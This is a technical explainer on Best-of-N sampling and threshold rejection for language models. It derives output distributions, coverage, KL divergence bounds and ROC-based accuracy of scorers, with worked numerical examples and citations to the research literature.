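# Best-of-N sampling and threshold rejection: output distributions, accuracy and compute

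## Two ways to pick an answer from many samples

A language model draws each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. With extra computing power, we can take advantage of this variation by running the model many times and keeping one of the answers. We usually choose it using scores that a second program gives to the answers.

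Best-of-N sampling and threshold rejection are the two simplest ways to use that number. Best-of-N draws a fixed number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. Threshold rejection draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score is high enough. Both leave the model unchanged and use extra computation when it answers, a practice researchers call test-time scaling. The two methods return a given answer with different probabilities, and for the same average number of samples, one can be right more often than the other.

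### The setting

A model called the *generator* answers the same prompt, such as an arithmetic word problem, many times. Each run produces one *sample*, a complete answer. The samples are independent because every run starts from the same prompt and has no access to the others. The temperature, which controls how random the draws are, must be above zero. At temperature zero, every run would give nearly the same text, so there would be nothing to choose between.

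Each sample is either correct or incorrect, but we don't know which when we choose an answer. The *base accuracy*, π, is the probability that a single sample is correct. A generator that solves a problem in three runs out of ten has π = 0.3 on that prompt. The same generator's π varies from prompt to prompt.

A *scorer*, a function that gives each sample a number, takes the place of the hidden label. Researchers also call it a verifier, usually when its job is to predict correctness, or a reward model, usually when it was trained on human preferences. It can also be an ordinary language model instructed to grade. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup, with one fixed query and a hidden correct-or-incorrect label. In its experiments, language models reasoned about each answer and then marked it from 0 to 10, and the score was the average of five such marks. Such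 a scorer makes mistakes, and its ROC curve describes how well it separates correct from incorrect answers.

### The two procedures

Best-of-N needs a whole number N.

1. Draw N independent samples from the generator.
2. Score all of them.
3. Return the sample with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

Threshold rejection needs a threshold τ on the scorer's scale.

1. Draw one sample and score it.
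2. If the score is at least τ, return the sample and stop.
3. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

Suppose four samples score 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, in that order. Best-of-4 returns the last one because it has the highest score. Threshold rejection with τ = 0.7 returns the second and never draws the other two. If the scores are instead 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, Best-of-4 returns the sample that scored 0.4, while threshold rejection rejects all four and draws a fifth.

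Best-of-N therefore uses a fixed number of draws, and the winning score varies from run to run. Threshold rejection sets a minimum score and keeps drawing until a sample reaches it, so the number of draws is random. If a single sample reaches the threshold with probability s, the *acceptance rate*, then the chance of needing more than k draws is (1−s)^k and the average number of draws is 1/s. With s = 0.25 the average is four, but a quarter of runs stop at the first draw and about 6% need more than ten.

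Unless otherwise stated, *compute* means the number of samples drawn and scored, which is N for Best-of-N and 1/s on average for threshold rejection. Dorner and colleagues use the same measure. It is crude because it treats a long answer like a short one and counts generating and scoring an answer as one unit, although scoring can take considerable compute when a scorer reasons through every answer five times. It also ignores waiting time, which differs in practice between the two procedures. Best-of-N can draw all N samples in parallel, whereas threshold rejection in its plain form requires checking each score before drawing another sample. Dorner and colleagues suspect that threshold rejection has had little attention as a way of improving answers for this reason and because the user controls the budget only indirectly, through τ.

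Worse, the loop never ends if no sample can meet the threshold. Welbl and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, when they used a toxicity score to filter a model's output. They wrote out the two procedures side by side and gave the threshold version a small probability ε of accepting a sample that fails the threshold. This ensures that the loop eventually ends, but with ε = 10^−8, some prompts could take a hundred million draws on average. For their toxicity evaluation, they combined the two procedures by accepting any sample whose toxicity fell below the threshold and stopping after at most four samples.

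### How Best-of-N came into use

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted a model to write Reddit post summaries that people would prefer. They collected human judgments on pairs of summaries and trained a reward model to predict those judgments. Their main method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator's weights to increase the reward of its outputs. As a simple alternative, they left the weights unchanged, sampled between 8 and 512 summaries (N) at temperature 0.7, and kept the one with the highest reward.

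A year later Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied the idea to questions with a right answer. They fine-tuned a generator on the training problems from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems they had built. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. These labels were imperfect, since a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. They then trained a verifier on the labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. At test time they drew 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved on plain fine-tuning by about as much as they would have expected from a model 30 times larger. With their 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as they drew more solutions, up to about 400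 per problem, and then began to fall.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared Best-of-N with reinforcement learning against the same reward model. The generator was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web before writing a long answer, and it produced 4, 16 or 64 answers per question. Human judges preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same generator 68% of the time. They preferred the answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning 58% of the time. One explanation the paper offers is specific to browsing. Web searches are unpredictable, and a model with 64 attempts visits many more sites, so the reward model can score the answers after seeing what the searches found. Best-of-N also used far more computation per question, so the comparison is not evidence that reinforcement learning is weaker when both methods use the same amount.

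By 2025 Anthropic was publishing Best-of-N scores beside single-attempt ones. The fine print of its *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), as quoted in the newsletter Interconnects, described extra results obtained by "sampling multiple sequences and selecting the single best via an internal scoring model". Interconnects found the presentation arguably misleading, because users had no access to the version of the model behind those scores. Later that year, Anthropic's page for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, averaged over ten trials without test-time compute. The page listed separate "high compute" scores that relied on parallel attempts, and the trade outlet R&D World gives the higher figure as 82%. The high-compute method put a pass-or-fail filter before Best-of-N. According to R&D World, Anthropic sampled several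 attempts in parallel, discarded any patch that broke the visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest.

### What "rejection sampling" can mean

Different papers use "rejection sampling" for different procedures. Nakano and colleagues headed their description of Best-of-N "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)", and Stiennon and colleagues captioned a figure "best-of-N rejection sampling". Dorner and colleagues use "rejection sampling" for the procedure that returns the first sample above a threshold. Calling that procedure *threshold rejection* avoids the confusion. "Rejection sampling" also has two other common meanings, one older and one newer.

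The older one comes from computational statistics. Suppose that a distribution p is hard to sample from, that an easier distribution q is available, and that some constant M satisfies p(y) ≤ M·q(y) for every outcome y. The classical method draws y from q and accepts it with probability

p(y) / (M·q(y)),

and otherwise draws again. The chance that a given attempt produces y and accepts it is q(y) times that ratio, which is p(y)/M. Accepted samples therefore follow p exactly, and the method needs M draws on average.

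Threshold rejection is a special case of rejection sampling. Let q be the generator's distribution, and let p be the same distribution restricted to samples that reach τ, so that p(y) = q(y)/s for those samples and zero for all others. Then M = 1/s, and the acceptance probability is 1 for samples that reach τ and 0 for the rest, so the acceptance step needs no randomness. The average number of draws is still 1/s. Threshold rejection also preserves the relative odds among acceptable samples. If the generator is twice as likely to produce one acceptable answer as another, that answer is also twice as likely to be returned.

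In its newer meaning, rejection sampling is a way to train a model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as generating several completions for each of many prompts, ranking them with a reward model, and fine-tuning the original model on the top ones. Successful versions have used 10 to 30 completions per prompt or more. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues trained Meta's chat models partly this way. They selected the best answer to each prompt from samples of their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned both that model and the smaller ones on the selected answers.

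Such a recipe often has no threshold. Keeping the top completion for each prompt is Best-of-N followed by a training run. Lambert also describes a variant that pools the completions for all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In an example with five prompts and four completions each, the top five include two completions for the third prompt and none for the fifth, so the choice of rule changes which prompts the model learns from. When Best-of-N and threshold rejection are used to pick a single answer, they return a sample to the user without changing the generator.

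### Coverage: what a perfect scorer would give

Suppose the scorer were perfect and gave every correct sample a higher score than every incorrect one. Best-of-N would then fail only if all N samples were incorrect. One sample is incorrect with probability 1−π, and the samples are independent, so the probability of success is

1 − (1−π)^N.

This quantity, the probability that at least one of N samples is correct, is called *coverage* or pass@N. With π = 0.3 and N = 4, it is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 0.76. Threshold rejection with the same perfect scorer keeps drawing until a correct sample appears, which takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, draws on average.

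The formula holds for one prompt. Over a set of prompts, coverage is the average of each prompt's coverage, and putting the average π into the formula overestimates it whenever the prompts differ in difficulty and N is more than one. For example, if one prompt has π = 0.6 and the generator never solves the other, the average π is again 0.3, but coverage at N = 4 is only about 0.49, since no number of samples helps with the second prompt.

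*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates coverage with a standard formula. Given n samples, of which c are correct, the formula gives the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct sample. With 10 samples and 3 correct ones, 35 of the 210 possible groups of four contain no correct sample, so the estimate of pass@4 is 0.83. Substituting the observed share of correct samples, 0.3, for π in 1 − (1−π)^4 would give 0.76, and this shortcut underestimates coverage on average.

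A real scorer's accuracy is lower than coverage because it can pick an incorrect sample even when the batch contains a correct one. At π = 0.3, 24% of batches of four contain no correct sample, so every scorer fails on them. Another 41% contain exactly one, which a random scorer would rank first only a quarter of the time. Averaged over all batches, a random scorer gives an accuracy of 0.30, the same as drawing one sample. A scorer with some real information will normally land between 0.30 and 0.76, and a misleading one can fall below 0.30. Larger batches raise coverage but also add incorrect samples, any of which might be scored too high. Threshold rejection is vulnerable to the same error, since an incorrect sample can pass the threshold before any correct one does.

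How much this matters depends on the task. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. Where a proof checker or unit tests can check each sample automatically, they treat higher coverage as higher performance. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues, one open-weight model solved 15.9% of the issues with a single attempt and 56% with 250. Word problems from the MATH dataset have no such checker. On 128 of them, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. When majority voting or reward models chose the final answer, the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

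## The distribution of the highest-scoring sample

Best-of-N's accuracy depends on which outputs it makes more likely and by how much. A short formula gives the probability that Best-of-N returns each output, using only the generator's probabilities and the scorer's ranking of the outputs.

### The probability of each output

For a fixed prompt, suppose for now that no two different outputs have the same score. Let A be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than an output y, and let B be the probability that it scores lower than y. Then A − B is the generator's probability of producing y.

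Best-of-N returns y when y is the highest-scoring output in the batch. All N samples score at or below y with probability A^N, because the samples are independent. Some of those batches don't contain y at all. In them every sample scores strictly below y, which happens with probability B^N. Subtracting gives

P_N(y) = A^N − B^N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this formula for a generator with finitely many possible outputs.

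Take a generator with three outputs whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in rising order of score. The chances of scoring at or below each output are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. For N = 3, the cubes of these numbers are 0.125, 0.512 and 1, and the differences between them are 0.125, 0.387 and 0.488. The same calculation works for any N:

| Output | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
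| Lowest score | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Middle score | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.387 | 0.296 | 0.106 |
| Highest score | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.488 | 0.672 | 0.893 |

The probability of selecting the middle-scoring output rises at first, because a second sample often replaces the lowest-scoring output with it. That probability falls once batches are large enough that they usually contain the highest-scoring output. If only the middle-scoring output were correct, accuracy would therefore rise and then fall as batch size increased.

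When several outputs share a score, A^N − B^N is the probability that the returned output is one of them. Random tie-breaking divides that probability among them in proportion to the generator's probabilities. If the scorer gave the two better outputs in the example the same score, their combined probability at N = 3 would still be 0.875, split three to two into 0.525 and 0.35. Such ties are common when a scorer gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10.

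For a real language model nobody can list all the outputs, so researchers estimate the distribution from a pool. They draw K samples once, rank them by score, and work out how often each would win if N of the K were picked at random. The sample ranked j-th from the bottom wins when it is picked and the other N − 1 all come from the j − 1 samples below it, which has probability

(j−1 choose N−1) / (K choose N).

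With a pool of K = 10 samples and batches of N = 4, the top sample scores highest in 84 of the 210 possible batches, the second in 56 and the third in 35. The bottom three never do. Averaging any property over the pool, such as length or quality, with each sample weighted by its share of the batches, estimates that property for the Best-of-N output. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) recommends this method over running Best-of-N many times because it uses every possible batch and the same pool can be reused for different values of N.

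### Score quantiles

A long answer has so many possible wordings that each one has a tiny probability, so treating the score as continuous is easier. Each sample is then described by its score quantile u, the share of the generator's samples that score below it. A single sample's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because by definition a tenth of samples lie in the bottom tenth, and the same holds for any other fraction.

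The winner's quantile is at most u only if all N quantiles are, and this has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density

N·u^(N−1),

which statisticians call the Beta(N, 1) distribution. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) goes through the same steps to write the average winning score as an integral over quantiles. Because a single sample's quantile has density 1, N·u^(N−1) is also the factor by which Best-of-N multiplies the generator's probability of an output at quantile u. At N = 4 the factor is 0.5 for a median output, 2.9 at the 90th percentile and 4 at the very top. Outputs below about the 63rd percentile become less likely, and those above it become more likely.

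As N grows, the highest-scoring sample comes from a narrower range at the top of the score distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64, about half of the highest-scoring samples lie above the 99th percentile. The exact share is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%, compared with 3.9% at N = 4. A scorer that is wrong only about its top 1% of outputs would therefore do little damage at N = 4, but at N = 64 nearly half of the selected answers would come from that 1%.

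These formulas depend on the ranking of the scores, not their size. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as doubling every score, adding a constant or taking logarithms of positive scores, preserves the ranking, so Best-of-N returns the same sample. Rounding scores to whole numbers can create ties and so change the output. With threshold rejection, anyone who rescales the scores must also rescale τ in the same way.

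### The N-fold cap

Best-of-N can return y only if at least one of the N samples is y. If the generator produces y with probability p, the probability of at least one y is 1 − (1−p)^N, which is never more than N·p. Best-of-N therefore returns any given output at most N times as often as the generator produces it in a single sample. This limit holds with or without ties, and it also applies to any set of outputs, such as all the answers that contain a particular mistake. If one sample in a million contains that mistake, at most 64 in a million Best-of-64 answers will contain it, however badly the scorer ranks them.

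Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring output with probability exactly 1 − (1−p)^N, because that output is selected whenever it appears. In the three-output example, this is 1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488, which is 2.44 times the output's single-sample probability of 0.2, compared with a maximum possible increase of 3 times. The increase comes close to N times only for an output that ranks near the top and is rare enough that it seldom appears twice in a batch.

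### Win rate against a single sample

The highest-scoring of N samples has an average quantile of N/(N+1), the mean of the density N·u^(N−1). This is 0.8 for four samples and about 0.985 for 64. *OrderGrad* (2026) uses the more general result that the j-th smallest of k uniform draws has a Beta(j, k+1−j) distribution, with mean j/(k+1).

The average quantile is also the *win rate*, the probability that the Best-of-N output outscores a fresh single sample from the generator, because an output at quantile u outscores a fresh sample with probability u. The win rate can also be derived without calculus. Suppose we draw N + 1 samples and give N of them to Best-of-N. When there are no ties, each of the N + 1 is equally likely to score highest, so the one left out wins with probability 1/(N+1) and the Best-of-N output wins with probability N/(N+1).

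Ties lower the win rate if each counts as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate is then at most N/(N+1) and falls short of it by at most (N−1)·δ/2, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely output. In the three-output example at N = 3, the win rate is 0.72 instead of 0.75. Some shortfall remains however many samples are drawn. With two equally likely outputs, Best-of-N returns the better one almost every time as N grows, but half of the fresh samples are that same output and tie with it, so the win rate approaches 0.75 rather than 1.

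This definition uses the scorer itself to decide which answer wins, so a high win rate is no evidence that the answers are better by any other standard. Without ties, the reward model that selected WebGPT's best-of-64 answers would have scored them higher than a single answer 64/65 of the time, or 98.5%, whereas human judges preferred them 68% of the time. The difference reflects disagreement between the reward model and the judges, and any noise in the judges' choices.

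### How far Best-of-N moves from the generator

Researchers usually measure how much Best-of-N changes the whole output distribution by the KL divergence of the new distribution from the generator's. This is the average, over the outputs that Best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A small KL divergence suggests that the generator's other abilities are largely intact, so papers on adjusting models to human preferences often plot reward or win rate against it.

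The N-fold cap shows at once that the KL divergence is at most log N, since no ratio exceeds N. For continuous scores the exact value follows from the density. The ratio at quantile u is N·u^(N−1), and its logarithm is

log N + (N−1)·log u.

The average of log u over the winner's distribution is −1/N, so the KL divergence is

log N − (N−1)/N.

This KL divergence is 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64. OpenAI explains the result by comparing Best-of-N with keeping only the top 1/N of the generator's samples, which would give a KL divergence of exactly log N. Best-of-N sometimes returns samples from below that top 1/N, and for large N its KL divergence is about one nat less than log N.

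Because KL divergence grows this slowly with N, moving far from the generator with Best-of-N takes a lot of compute. In the settings OpenAI had studied by 2022, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples for each answer to reach the same divergence. At small divergences, however, OpenAI found that Best-of-N improved more per nat than reinforcement learning did.

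Reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence also has a different target distribution. For a given KL divergence, the highest average reward comes from multiplying each output's probability by e^(β·r), where r is its reward and β sets the strength, and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. With β fixed, doubling every reward strengthens this distribution's preference for high-reward outputs but doesn't change the Best-of-N distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for N of at least 2 and rewards without ties, the two distributions are identical only if β·r equals (N−1)·log u plus a constant, which makes e^(β·r) proportional to u^(N−1). The reward model would have to produce rewards with that particular distribution, and a different N would need a different β.

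The two distributions can be close without being identical. The same paper considers a simplified generator in which each step depends only on a limited stretch of the preceding text, with a reward that adds up over the steps. If N grows exponentially with the length of the output, the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by the length, tends to zero. This result concerns very long outputs and very large N, and the total divergence can still be sizeable.

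### The KL formula is an upper bound

Researchers used the expression log N − (N−1)/N for several years as the exact KL divergence of Best-of-N. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used it for its Best-of-N models in 2020, and later work on reward models did the same. OpenAI gave the condition that no single output has positive probability. No language model strictly meets this condition, because text is discrete and every answer the model can give has positive probability.

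By 2024 Beirami and colleagues had shown that the formula is only an upper bound and can be far too high. Their first example has two equally likely outputs, one scoring higher than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if all N samples are that output, which has probability 1/2^N. As N grows, the better output's probability rises from 0.5 towards 1, so it can at most double, and the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At N = 4 the true value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64. At N = 64 the true value is 0.69 and the formula gives 3.17.

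Dividing the interval from 0 to 1 among the outputs shows why the gap arises. Each output gets a segment as long as its probability, and the segments are arranged in order of increasing score. Drawing a sample is then equivalent to picking a uniform random number and returning the output whose segment contains it. Best-of-N is equivalent to picking N such numbers and returning the output at the largest one. The formula gives the KL divergence for the position of the largest number, but the user sees only which segment it fell in. The factor N·u^(N−1) varies within a segment, and best-of-N multiplies the output's probability by the average of that factor over the segment. This averaging can reduce the KL divergence but never increase it, by the data processing inequality.

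When every segment is very short, the factor hardly varies within it and the formula is accurate. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2N(N−1)·δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. The formula is therefore close when N²·δ is much smaller than 1, a condition that also makes repeated outputs in a batch unlikely. If no output has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 64 is at most 0.008 nats. If one output has a probability of 0.01, the bound at N = 64 is about 81 nats, which is useless because the formula itself gives only 3.17 nats.

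The error also has a lower bound. When N is much larger than 1/ε, where ε is the probability of the highest-scoring output, Best-of-N returns that output almost every time. Its KL divergence then levels off near log(1/ε) while the formula's value keeps rising, so the error grows roughly like log(N·ε).

The accuracy of the formula depends on the prompt. A request for an essay has a vast number of possible answers, each with a tiny probability, whereas a short factual question may have one dominant answer. Beirami and colleagues tested selected prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the generator's own probability of each answer as the score. For prompts with little variation in the answers, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula gave values that were clearly too high even at N of about 20. The same happened when they scored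 answers by brevity.

As a replacement, they propose an estimator that uses the probability of the output that Best-of-N actually returns. A language model can calculate this probability for its own text. If q is that probability and m = (1−q)^N, the estimate is

m·[log N + (N−1)·log(1−q) − (N−1)/N] + (1−m)·log((1−m)/q).

The calculation assumes that the returned output has the highest possible score and so occupies the last segment, of length q. The first term applies the original reasoning to everything below that segment, treating it as continuous. The second term is the returned output's contribution to the KL divergence. When q is tiny, the estimate reduces to the original formula, and when N·q is large, it approaches log(1/q). In the two-output example at N = 4, the estimate is 0.50, which is closer to the true value of 0.46 than the original formula's 0.64.

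Since q varies from run to run, the estimate has to be averaged over several runs. Beirami and colleagues prove that each estimate lies between zero and the value given by the old formula. They also conjecture that the average is never below the true KL divergence, and this held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

The estimate is least stable when the highest-scoring output is rare, because most batches don't contain it. In one of the paper's test cases, the highest-scoring of five outputs has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. At N = 100, nearly all batches return the best of the four common outputs, so the true KL divergence is about 1.41 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. The true divergence stays near 1.41 until N is in the thousands, when the rare output begins to appear regularly, and then rises towards log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. An estimate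 from a few small batches would miss this rise.

Papers that plotted reward or win rate against the formula overstated how far Best-of-N had moved from the generator, so its true curves are at least as good as the published ones.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, responding to an earlier version of that work, gives a different proof of the bound that also covers infinitely many outputs and, under a further assumption, outputs that share a score. It turns the scores into exponentially distributed random numbers and then applies the data processing inequality. The same argument works for many other measures of distance between distributions. Each bound is the value for continuous scores, so it follows directly from the density N·u^(N−1):

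| Measure | Upper bound | N = 4 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the generator | log N − (N−1)/N | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | N − 1 − log N | 1.61 | 58.8 |
| Total variation | N^(−1/(N−1)) − N^(−N/(N−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Chi-squared | (N−1)²/(2N−1) | 1.29 | 31.3 |
| Hellinger | 2(1−√N)²/(N+1) | 0.40 | 1.51 |

Total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is already 47% at N = 4. The KL divergence in the opposite direction averages over the generator's outputs instead of those that Best-of-N returns, and it grows almost in proportion to N. Best-of-N never makes an output more than N times as likely, but it can make a low-scoring output almost impossible, and this opposite divergence is sensitive to such losses. Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence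 and gives more weight to large ratios as its order rises. The bound tends to log N as the order goes to infinity, which matches the N-fold cap. Later work analyzes variants of Best-of-N. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, for example, bounds the KL divergence of a softened version that doesn't always return the top sample.

### The runner-up as a threshold

The density N·u^(N−1) rises smoothly with the score, whereas threshold rejection gives equal weight to all samples above its threshold. However, given the second-highest score in the batch, the highest-scoring sample has exactly the distribution that threshold rejection would produce with that score as its threshold.

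Assume continuous scores and N of at least 2. Given the runner-up's score, the winner has the generator's distribution restricted to outputs that score above the runner-up. Threshold rejection produces the same distribution when τ is the runner-up's score. To see why, suppose the last sample drawn is the winner, so that the runner-up is the highest-scoring of the other N − 1 samples. The last sample is independent of the others, so the only restriction on it is that it scores above the runner-up. The order of drawing makes no difference, so the same is true whichever sample wins.

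For example, among all batches of four whose second-highest score is 0.8, the winners have the same distribution as single samples that scored above 0.8. *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (2022) states the general theorem. Given the i-th smallest of n draws, the larger ones are distributed like n − i independent draws from the original distribution restricted to values above it. When n = N and i = N − 1, the only larger draw is the winner.

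Best-of-N is therefore threshold rejection with a random threshold. The density of the threshold's quantile v is a product of three factors. Any of the N samples can be the winner, the highest of the other N − 1 has density (N−1)·v^(N−2), and the winner beats it with probability 1 − v. Together they give

N(N−1)·v^(N−2)·(1−v),

the Beta(N−1, 2) distribution, whose mean is (N−1)/(N+1). The factor 1 − v is easy to forget. Without it, the result would be the distribution of the highest of N − 1 samples in general, including the batches in which the remaining sample fails to beat it.

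Averaging over the threshold recovers the original density. With the threshold at v, an output at quantile u has density 1/(1−v) if u is above v and zero otherwise. Multiplying by the threshold's density cancels the factor 1 − v, and integrating the result, N(N−1)·v^(N−2), from 0 to u gives N·u^(N−1). This density rises smoothly because a higher-scoring output exceeds more of the possible thresholds, although any single threshold leaves the relative odds of the outputs above it unchanged.

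The second-highest score in a batch, which acts as the threshold for the highest-scoring sample, varies a good deal when N is small. At N = 4, its quantile in the generator's score distribution averages 0.6, but it falls below the median in 31% of batches and above the 0.75 quantile in 26%. A fixed threshold that needs four draws on average to accept a sample is always at the 0.75 quantile.

With discrete outputs, the winner and the runner-up can have the same score, as they do in 39% of batches in the three-output example at N = 3. The connection still holds if each sample also receives a random number to break ties. The threshold is then the runner-up's score together with its random number, and a new sample with the same score passes only if its random number is higher.

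Suppose someone draws N samples with continuous scores, keeps only the second-highest score as a threshold, and then draws new samples until one beats it. The final sample has exactly the Best-of-N distribution. For a threshold at quantile v, the second stage takes 1/(1−v) draws on average. Averaged over the Beta(N−1, 2) distribution of v, this is exactly N, the same number that Best-of-N uses. However, the number of second-stage draws has infinite variance, because the threshold is occasionally so high that very few new samples beat it.

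## How well a scorer separates correct from incorrect answers

Best-of-N accuracy depends on where the scorer ranks the correct answers. The receiver operating characteristic curve, or *ROC curve*, describes this ranking for one prompt and one generator.

### The ROC curve

For a threshold τ, the *true positive rate*, T, is the share of correct samples that reach the threshold, and the *false positive rate*, F, is the share of incorrect samples that reach it. A perfect scorer has a threshold with T = 1 and F = 0, while a scorer whose scores are independent of correctness has T = F at every threshold.

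Lowering the threshold raises both T and F, from 0 when the threshold accepts no samples to 1 when it accepts all of them. The ROC curve plots T against F at each threshold, so it runs from the origin to (1, 1). The part near the origin describes the highest-scoring samples.

The simplest useful scorer gives only two scores, high and low, such as whether a program passes or fails a set of unit tests. Suppose 80% of correct samples and 20% of incorrect ones score high, so T = 0.8 and F = 0.2. The running example uses this scorer on a prompt with π = 0.3. Out of 100 samples, 30 are correct and 24 of those score high, while 70 are incorrect and 14 of those score high. The ROC curve consists of two straight lines, from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8) and from there to (1, 1).

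The area under the ROC curve, or *AUROC*, is the probability that a random correct sample outscores a random incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. In the running example, the correct sample scores strictly higher with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ties with probability 0.32, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. A scorer that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) measures accept-or-reject verifiers by Youden's index, J = T − F. For a two-valued scorer, the AUROC is (1 + J)/2, so either measure can be computed from the other.

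### Precision

*Precision* is the share of accepted samples that are correct. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability πT, and both incorrect and accepted with probability (1−π)F. The acceptance rate s is the sum of the two, and Bayes' rule gives

precision = πT / (πT + (1−π)F).

Threshold rejection returns a random accepted sample, so its accuracy is the precision at its threshold. In the running example, accepting only high scores raises accuracy from 30% to 0.24/0.38, or 63%, and takes 1/0.38, or about 2.6, draws on average. Only about 10% of the low-scoring samples are correct.

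The formula is easier to use with odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being incorrect:

odds after acceptance = π/(1−π) × T/F.

The base odds are 3 to 7 and T/F is 4, so the odds after acceptance are 12 to 7. With the same T and F, precision is 17% on a harder prompt with π = 0.05 and 94% on an easy one with π = 0.8. Precision therefore depends on both the quality of the scorer and the difficulty of the prompt. The ROC curve does not depend on π, because T is computed only from correct samples and F only from incorrect ones.

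### The slope of the curve

The slope at a point on the curve is the *likelihood ratio*, the rate at which correct samples receive that score divided by the rate at which incorrect samples do. If a scorer has only a few possible scores, each score adds one straight segment to the curve. The segment rises by the share of correct samples with that score and runs across by the share of incorrect samples with it. In the running example, the slope is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the high score and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the low score.

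Multiplying the base odds by the slope gives the odds that a sample with exactly that score is correct. The ratio T/F in the precision formula is instead the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen point, and it averages over all scores at or above the threshold. The two slopes are equal for the high score in the running example because no score lies above it.

### Concavity

An ROC curve is *concave* if its slope never rises as F increases. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that the curve is concave exactly when a higher score never makes correctness less likely. Moving right along the curve means moving to lower scores. The odds of correctness at each score are the base odds times the slope there, so the slope and the chance of being correct fall together.

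A range of high scores that go mostly to wrong answers breaks concavity. Suppose the scorer in the running example splits its high score into a 9 and a 10, and that a persuasive but mistaken style of solution tends to get the 10:

| Mark | Share of correct samples | Share of incorrect samples | Slope | Chance of being correct at π = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 7.8 | 77% |
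| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 10% |

A threshold of 9 still gives a precision of 63%, but raising it to 10 cuts precision to 8%. Best-of-N returns a sample scored 10 whenever the batch contains one, which happens in 27% of batches of four and 99% of batches of 64. The problem lowers the AUROC only from 0.80 to 0.76.

Merging the 9 and the 10 into one mark restores the original scorer. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) shows that merging neighbouring marks like this gives the best-fitting curve when the slopes must stay in order. Ranking the 9 above the 10 would raise the AUROC further, to 0.84. Sorting samples by their likelihood ratio gives the best possible curve, and *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) notes that this curve is always concave.

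Both repairs need samples whose correctness is known, and if there are few of them, a non-concave stretch of the curve may be due to chance. Gneiting and Vogel observe that curves estimated from data are typically not concave. Dorner and colleagues assume concavity in their proof that threshold rejection does at least as well as Best-of-N, but they found some non-concavity on one GSM8K question with a small Llama model as the scorer.

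### Equal AUROC, different top scores

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a correct and an incorrect sample, including pairs in which both score too low for either method to return them. Two scorers can therefore have the same AUROC and differ greatly among their highest scores. All three two-valued scorers below have an AUROC of 0.8:

| Scorer | T | F | Precision of the high score at π = 0.3 | Average draws to get one |
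|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% | 2.6 |
| Never accepts an incorrect sample | 0.6 | 0 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Never rejects a correct sample | 1 | 0.4 | 52% | 1.7 |

As N grows, the accuracy of Best-of-N approaches the precision in the fourth column. It can therefore approach 52% with one scorer and 100% with another, even if both scorers have the same AUROC.

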